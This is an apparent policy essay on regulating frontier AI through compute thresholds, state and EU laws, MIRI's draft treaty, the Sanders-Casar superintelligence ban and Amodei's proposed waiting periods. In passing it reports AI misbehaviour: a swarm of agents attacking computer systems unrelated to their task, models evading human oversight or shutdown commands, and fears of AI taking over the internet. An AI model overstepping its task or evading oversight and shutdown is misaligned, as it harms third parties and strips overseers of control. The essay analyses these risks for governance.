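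Chinese substitutes remain scarce, however, mainly because export controls also cover memory and chipmaking machines. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. It does not expect Huawei to close the gap before 2030. Controls on the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, also keep Huawei's manufacturing partner from matching TSMC. A limit on finished chips alone would probably have sped up Chinese substitutes considerably.

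## Laws that single out the largest training runs

Chip export limits apply to chips regardless of how the buyer uses them. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have also written rules for training runs, based on the total number of operations used to train a model. Under the laws now in force, that total determines who has to test models, report problems and publish safety plans, but no training run is forbidden because of its size.

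### Estimating the size of a run

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a token passes through a model in training, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. The total is therefore roughly

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

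Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. DeepSeek-V3 is larger than Llama, with 671 billion parameters, but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's.

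Companies often keep their training compute secret. Outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4, or from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records to know whether a model exceeds a threshold.

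Even the developer needs rules for counting the computing used in a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, the part of a run that crashes and starts again, or anything a model learns after release. Lawmakers could settle each of these points, but two states might settle them differently, and the law could then cover a model in one state but not the other.

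### What the laws require

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
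| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, secure unreleased weights, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

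In the EU, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that it poses "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate a model because of what it can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, nevertheless expects the threshold to matter more than "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff officials have. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but only on the basis of the model's risks.

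California counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that large developers must also manage the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that it evades human oversight. Covering internal use matters for a frontier law because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

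Illinois has since passed a similar law. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the purpose of California's law as producing evidence, so that later legislators know more about the risks than current ones do. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that the law sets no standard a model must meet before release. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory outside checks and "kill switches", among other things.

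Even these duties met resistance. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to pay for yearly outside audits. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits. The federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Three states passed their laws anyway, which shows that light duties on a few rich companies are politically possible. The laws are much weaker evidence that a rule taking a model away from its users could pass.

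### How many models the laws cover

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed that level. The 33 models came from 12 developers, most of them well-known AI companies, though the list also included the oil company Saudi Aramco. Epoch AI put only two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at about 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and the true figure could be below 10²⁶.

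These numbers were likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that other models would trail it much as they had in the past. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 if investment stalled to 528 if it boomed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) started from the world's total stock of computing power and forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵. Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly known models and leaves out fine-tuned versions, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

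Hardware no longer does much to keep developers from passing either threshold. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100 chips. At 40 percent of their full 16-bit speed, it could do 10²⁵ operations in about six hours and 10²⁶ in less than three days. Huawei's site at Horinger, with a fourteenth of that capacity, would need about five weeks to do 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

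The number of companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, because each large developer releases several. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. The revenue test in California and New York keeps small companies out of most duties, however cheap computing becomes. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* accepts that the two tests together give the law a clear and narrow scope for now, but calls for a better definition of a frontier model.

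### How capability moves below a fixed line

Suppose that a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods divide the compute needed for that skill by r each year, a developer can reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP after

t = ln 10 / ln r years

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
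| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of its training text, and let the value of each grow by a constant percentage a year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar estimates, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold and a study of open-model prices that found about threefold.

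The 60-fold rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI and has proposed an international limit on training. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a benchmark index, the analyst drew a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The average slope, weighted by the analyst's judgement, was 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. MIRI forecast a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

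The two estimates measure partly different things. Ho and colleagues looked at the initial training stage, while MIRI included later stages such as reinforcement learning, which have brought much of the recent progress. MIRI also measured how quickly later developers catch up with a capability already demonstrated by someone else. That rate is more relevant to a legal threshold, but MIRI's estimate is less reliable because each line is based on only a few models.

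Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. It lists several reasons for doubt. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Trend lines fitted to a handful of models have sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. One of the author's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this assumption might have made the paper's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

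Much of the measured progress may also depend on the growth of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to developers switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but that scale is at least 100,000 times larger than any run in the experiments.

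If that is right, a law that stopped training runs from growing would also slow some, but not all, of the progress that undermines it. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for a large part of the gains, and developers can keep improving their data without larger runs.

### Distillation, inference and open weights

Developers can also produce a strong model without a large run by distilling a stronger one. American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of this practice. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. At the same ratio, the student of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the European threshold. Because distillation requires a trained teacher, it spreads existing capabilities to models below a threshold more than it creates new ones there.

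Developers can also avoid training thresholds by using more compute at inference, when the model is answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and it did better the longer it ran. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and a few months later o3-mini matched o1 in those fields. Epoch AI thinks the mini models were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put them below both the European and Californian thresholds.

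A simple model of this trade-off assumes that a developer who halves training compute can make up for it by doubling inference compute. A model trained with a tenth of the threshold could then match one at the threshold by using ten times as much compute for each answer. However, *The Closing Window* points out that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, only large data centres can supply it, and those are the easiest sites for a government to watch.

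California counts every stage of training, which solves part of the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the stages after initial training once took about 1 percent of all training computation and by 2025 took perhaps 10 to 20 percent. But counting training operations still leaves out the computing that users pay for after training.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much these methods can achieve together. DeepSeek built it on V3, which used about a third of the training compute set as the EU's threshold. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, DeepSeek seemed to have caught up with it. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone can remove its safeguards.

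The strongest open-weight models come from China, so Parekh's estimate that American developers lead by about nine months roughly indicates how far open models trail the best closed ones. A regulator who finds a dangerous capability in a new closed model may therefore have less than a year before anyone can download something similar. Closed developers also overtake one another quickly. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, GPT-4 led for about a year, but the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

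### A fixed line or a moving one

Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on how to define frontier AI for a law, found that people used the term in two ways. Some meant whatever is most advanced at the time, which changes as the field advances. Others meant any model above a certain level of risk, which will eventually include models far behind the leaders. The choice of definition determines what should happen to a compute threshold as training runs grow and methods improve.

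Suppose a law applies to training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, lawmakers have the following options after two years. The last column multiplies each threshold by nine, the efficiency gain over those two years, to show how capable a model just below the threshold could be.

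| What lawmakers do | Threshold after two years | Equivalent compute with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the line fixed | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Raise it with the largest runs | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Lower it as methods improve | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

A fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary models every year, yet the models just below it still become more capable. A threshold that rises with the largest runs continues to cover few models. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only about 11 new models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But a model just below the rising threshold would be equivalent to a run 225 times as large as the one the law originally singled out.

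A compute threshold can keep restricting the same level of capability only if it falls over time, and it would soon cover far more than the largest training runs. If a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP were cut threefold each year, it would come close to the European threshold within two years. If it were cut tenfold each year, it would reach 10²³ FLOP in three years, a level that at least 324 models had already passed by May 2025. Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so at the threefold rate the cost of reaching a given capability would fall nearly fourfold a year.

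If a law only requires reports, a badly placed threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies or leaves officials poorly informed. Toner and Fist therefore favour the moving definition for such laws, which are meant to let governments see what is happening at the frontier. If a law banned training above a threshold, a badly placed one would either deprive people of useful products or fail to stop dangerous models.

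The argument over a fixed compute threshold has already reached Congress. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He exaggerates how many companies the bill would cover, but the forecasts support his claim that the number would grow. A revenue test like California's would address much of his complaint.

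LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) warned that numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become obsolete and would need updating. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. In California, a state agency reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which has to pass a law to change them.

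### Filters, developers and cheap models

The experts Newsom consulted after his veto treated compute as a first filter. A regulator would use it to decide which models to study more closely, then look at what those models can do and how many people use them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want officials to be able to replace the metric as well as change the cutoff.

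A threshold works well as a filter when most of its mistakes are models it did not need to catch, because a closer review can exempt them. It misses any dangerous model that falls below it. Toner and Fist also expect developers to find creative ways to stay below any threshold that triggers heavy duties. They compare this to American bank customers who split their transactions into sums below $10,000 because banks must report larger ones.

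Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose regulating the company instead of the model. The law would cover any developer that spent more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. It would apply to everything the company did, including small reasoning models such as o1-mini, models it used only internally, and its protection of secret algorithms. Officials would not have to recalculate the size of each run or decide which computing counted towards it.

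A company-based trigger is better for supervision than compute alone, but it has gaps. It would not cover a small company that copies a dangerous capability cheaply, or a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no business in the country. A revenue test, which California uses, also misses a rich laboratory that has not yet sold anything. A company-based trigger also does not help lawmakers decide where to set a prohibition, because it identifies the developers worth watching without showing which of their models is too dangerous to build.

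Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, doubt that the leaders will stay far ahead. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with someone who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The small budget therefore buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year, while the leader gets 14 times as much. A model's error, or loss, falls with compute C as

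L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The term 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute is used. Each further multiplication of compute reduces loss by less, so the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and shrinks to 0.09 after ten. By then the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as its rival.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a small difference in loss may still decide who wins a contest or whether a long task succeeds. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks where a model must get several steps right in a row. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn from reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, the methods behind much of the frontier's current progress. In their evidence from real models, cheap models at a fixed inference price have been catching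 up quickly, but the gap among models of a fixed size looks constant or even growing.

Their equations also imply that the $1,000 developer takes almost twice as long as the leader to reach any given level of loss. It matches the leader's third year after about 5.8 years and the leader's fifth year after about 9.7. So the later the leader reaches a dangerous level, the longer the $1,000 developer takes to follow, even though the difference in their losses becomes hard to notice. This delay matters more for regulation than the shrinking gap in loss. A government that restricted the frontier at a dangerous level would still have to deal with cheap models when they reached it.

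## Proposals to stop or slow development above a limit

The laws in force let developers train models of any size as long as they test them and report on them. Some people want governments to go further. Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American ban on superintelligence. Amodei would make developers wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. These proposals differ greatly in how much of the industry they would disrupt.

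### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They want it to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, so their proposed treaty limits training compute instead and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

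| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The treaty's upper limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. Colossus 2 could do that much computing in about 40 minutes. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The treaty would therefore stop far more than the largest training runs, and hardly any developer could build a competitive general-purpose model under it. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and better methods will have made models trained at the limit more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

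People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But they could do little to improve existing general-purpose models, because the limit on further training is about a fortieth of the compute used for R1.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Otherwise, better algorithms would keep lowering the compute needed for a dangerous model, until inspectors had to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

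The United States and China would lead the treaty's executive council, and each could gather its own evidence on whether the other was complying. Members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, impose sanctions on violators and, if those failed, take other steps to disrupt a project. The draft needs both countries because neither could stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by only those two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

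They acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful capabilities, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. They also admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign it, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be housed in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By comparison, the new American rule on rented computing allows Chinese companies the equivalent of about 758 H100s in a single data centre before the supplier needs a licence.

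The limit has to be that low because a small cluster can make up for its size by running longer. At 40 percent of their full speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to do 10²² operations and five years to do 10²⁴. A single unmonitored cluster is therefore not a practical way to train a forbidden model, but many working together might be. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, exchange data faster than an ordinary internet connection allows, or work together on a job.

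Inspectors would first have to find the chips that companies have already bought. New chips are easier to track because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China, a hidden data centre with a hundredth of them could do 10²⁴ operations in less than five days. Monitoring most of the world's chips would therefore achieve little if a few thousand were missing.

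Koonin's objection that outsiders cannot tell what a computer is calculating still applies after inspectors have found the chips. To find out, inspectors would have to enter data centres that also hold customers' records, trade secrets and sometimes military work. A rule aimed at a few dangerous projects would subject universities, banks and hospitals to inspection if they owned more than $500,000 worth of chips, or push them to rent computing from a monitored site.

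Supporters reply that inspectors need to make only a fairly crude distinction, between a cluster that is training a model and one that is running an existing model. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might show which it is without revealing the data. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until such devices are ready, and fewer visits afterwards. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

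The reply describes a promising research programme more than a working system. Barnett himself says that the monitoring devices have to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. If states did not trust the devices, they could demand to see every workload, or switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would end the ordinary use of AI that the treaty is meant to protect. The comparison with nuclear sites is also imperfect, because missile bases had no commercial customers. Reinforcement learning makes it harder for inspectors to tell training from ordinary use, since a model trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for a customer.

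The objection holds for now because, although a government could limit its ban to large training runs, it could not yet check compliance without inspecting a lot of harmless computing.

### Why the treaty stops training rather than use

A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions, and the developer could keep one more easily than any thief could. Barnett concludes that a company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it had done so, so inspectors would then have to watch small clusters too.

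Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the discovery of more efficient training methods and the creation of a dangerous model. Others are political. As companies, armies and households come to depend on AI, stopping its development would do more visible harm. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and people may grow attached to AI assistants and companions. Lost jobs and misuse could instead increase public support for restraint.

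Letting people keep their existing models would reduce this resistance, as Barnett says, but would not remove it. An investor who had paid for a data centre expecting better models would still lose money, and so would a company that had planned its products around those better models.

No one knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends some less demanding steps now. Governments could record where chips go, require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards rented computing and keep chip manufacturing concentrated. These steps would also help a government that did not favour a halt but wanted to slow development or impose safety rules.

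The case for leaving inference unrestricted has also weakened since MIRI published its draft in November 2025. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful successor. A year later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This suggests that a treaty signed today might have to restrict how AI companies use the models they already have, although it does not show that those models could produce a catastrophic successor.

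### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

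In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence with two tests, and a system has to meet only one. The first is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government. The second is whether its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or whether someone could easily modify it to reach that level.

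The best models now on sale probably meet the second test, because a broad range does not mean every domain and it is unclear from the summary whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Amodei, whose company sells such models, writes that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". The libertarian magazine Reason made this argument in the title of its November article, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

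The sponsors describe a narrower target. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar says Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control". The announcement also refers to systems that surpass human intelligence, whereas the summary includes those that only match it. An agency that removes dangerous abilities from models presumably expects some of those models to stay in use. But Casar also says present models are already too powerful to control properly, which suggests that he wants the ban to cover some of them.

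A court would go by the definition, and few companies would risk a 20-year sentence by counting on a lenient reading. The bill as summarised could therefore take products away from their users. MIRI's treaty would not, even though MIRI fears superintelligence at least as much. Congress could fix this by dropping the second test or by requiring performance well beyond that of the best human experts.

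In November, Reason reported that Casar had called a ban limited to recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a law would restrict one way of building AI without affecting most customers. Congress would still have to decide how much help from AI is too much. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, AI models write 80 percent of Anthropic's code. A ban on all such help would outlaw the way companies like Anthropic now write software, while a ban on only fully automated research might allow almost anything as long as one person remained nominally in charge.

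### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's answer to this problem is to let AI help with research, but not straight away. He first called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

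He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of work on present models could now greatly reduce the danger. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments.

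The November essay turns this into five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
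- A developer with a much more capable new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- Government would pace the frontier as a whole.

The waiting period prohibits very little. A company could sell the new model to hospitals and banks on the first day if it passed the required tests, and could continue its own research with older models. The evaluators inside the company could check that its engineers complied. Amodei would also let the government block releases, training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. That power could restrict much more than the waiting period does, depending on how officials judged risk.

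He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

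### How much time a wait would gain

Olle Häggström (2026) disagrees in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control of its AI. Waiting 14 days per generation would then gain 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days per generation would gain 12 to 18 months.

That sum assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but researchers would keep working with their older models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, allowed for this in a computer model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that 60-to-90-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With 14-day waits,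 those delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are median results with wide uncertainty, but they rest on the sound argument that a developer loses less than the full waiting period if its previous model is nearly as useful for research.

A cap on research computing might gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing to make models more capable, with independent auditors checking the accounts. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of runaway improvement by about a year. In one illustration, a company cuts the research share of its computing from 64 percent to 19 percent, and the share that serves customers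 rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. Customers would wait longer for better models but have much more computing for using existing ones. Unlike most of the other proposals, the cap would therefore offer ordinary users something in return for slower progress.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean rate the cap on AI R&D compute as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. They also distinguish waiting periods that bind only the developer from those that bind its customers too. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only its own research, so a rival that bought access to a new model in those 14 days could use it to build a competing one. To close this gap, a legal waiting period would also have to apply to AI companies that buy access.

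Amodei is less keen on such caps. According to Lifland, he would rather block models that reach certain capability thresholds before safety and security have caught up. Capability thresholds track danger more closely than compute thresholds do, but they require someone to decide when a model is safe enough. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve dangerous models anyway. Lifland also worries about contested judgements but would still let the government block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

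How long a delay should last also depends on China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and can use it to run more experiments and AI workers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal.

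These are good reasons to think that the United States could spare a few months. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants an international agreement and cites MIRI's draft as one model. Narrow national rules might be enough if Amodei is right that a year or two of careful work would greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland is right, they would only allow time to negotiate an agreement much closer to the treaty, with its inspectors and limits on research.

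### Support from the industry, and suspicion of it

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, arguing that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted the means to impose a limit but did not propose one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters and opponents can imagine whatever policy suits them.

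Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it. Their support is limited evidence against the prediction that a limit on the frontier would meet the same resistance as a ban, because the limits Amodei describes in most detail would leave companies free to sell their models and would bind their rivals equally. So far, Anthropic has imposed on itself a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it recommends for everyone.

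Critics suspect the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who attacked the draft federal safety bill, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already carries out the tests it wants the law to require of others. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because either the industry's backers would pay their salaries, or they would earn far less than the people they were checking and then apply for jobs with them.

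Robert O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' letter, rejects such suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, saying that every signatory he knows is sincere. That may well be true, but the employees' sincerity doesn't settle what the rules would do for their employers. Some details count against the charge of capture. Companies that seek protection through regulation usually ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the rules should not shield a company from liability. Karpf's worry about the evaluators is harder to dismiss, though the November plan partly addresses it by making their access a legal requirement.

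In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Publicly supporting a law is very different from privately agreeing to hold back products, but the suit shows why companies might hesitate to coordinate by themselves. Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination would need the government's help.

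So far the federal government has preferred a voluntary approach. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 encouraged companies to adopt measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but it is not legally binding. It sets no limit on the size of a training run, on a model's capabilities or on how soon a model may help build its successor.

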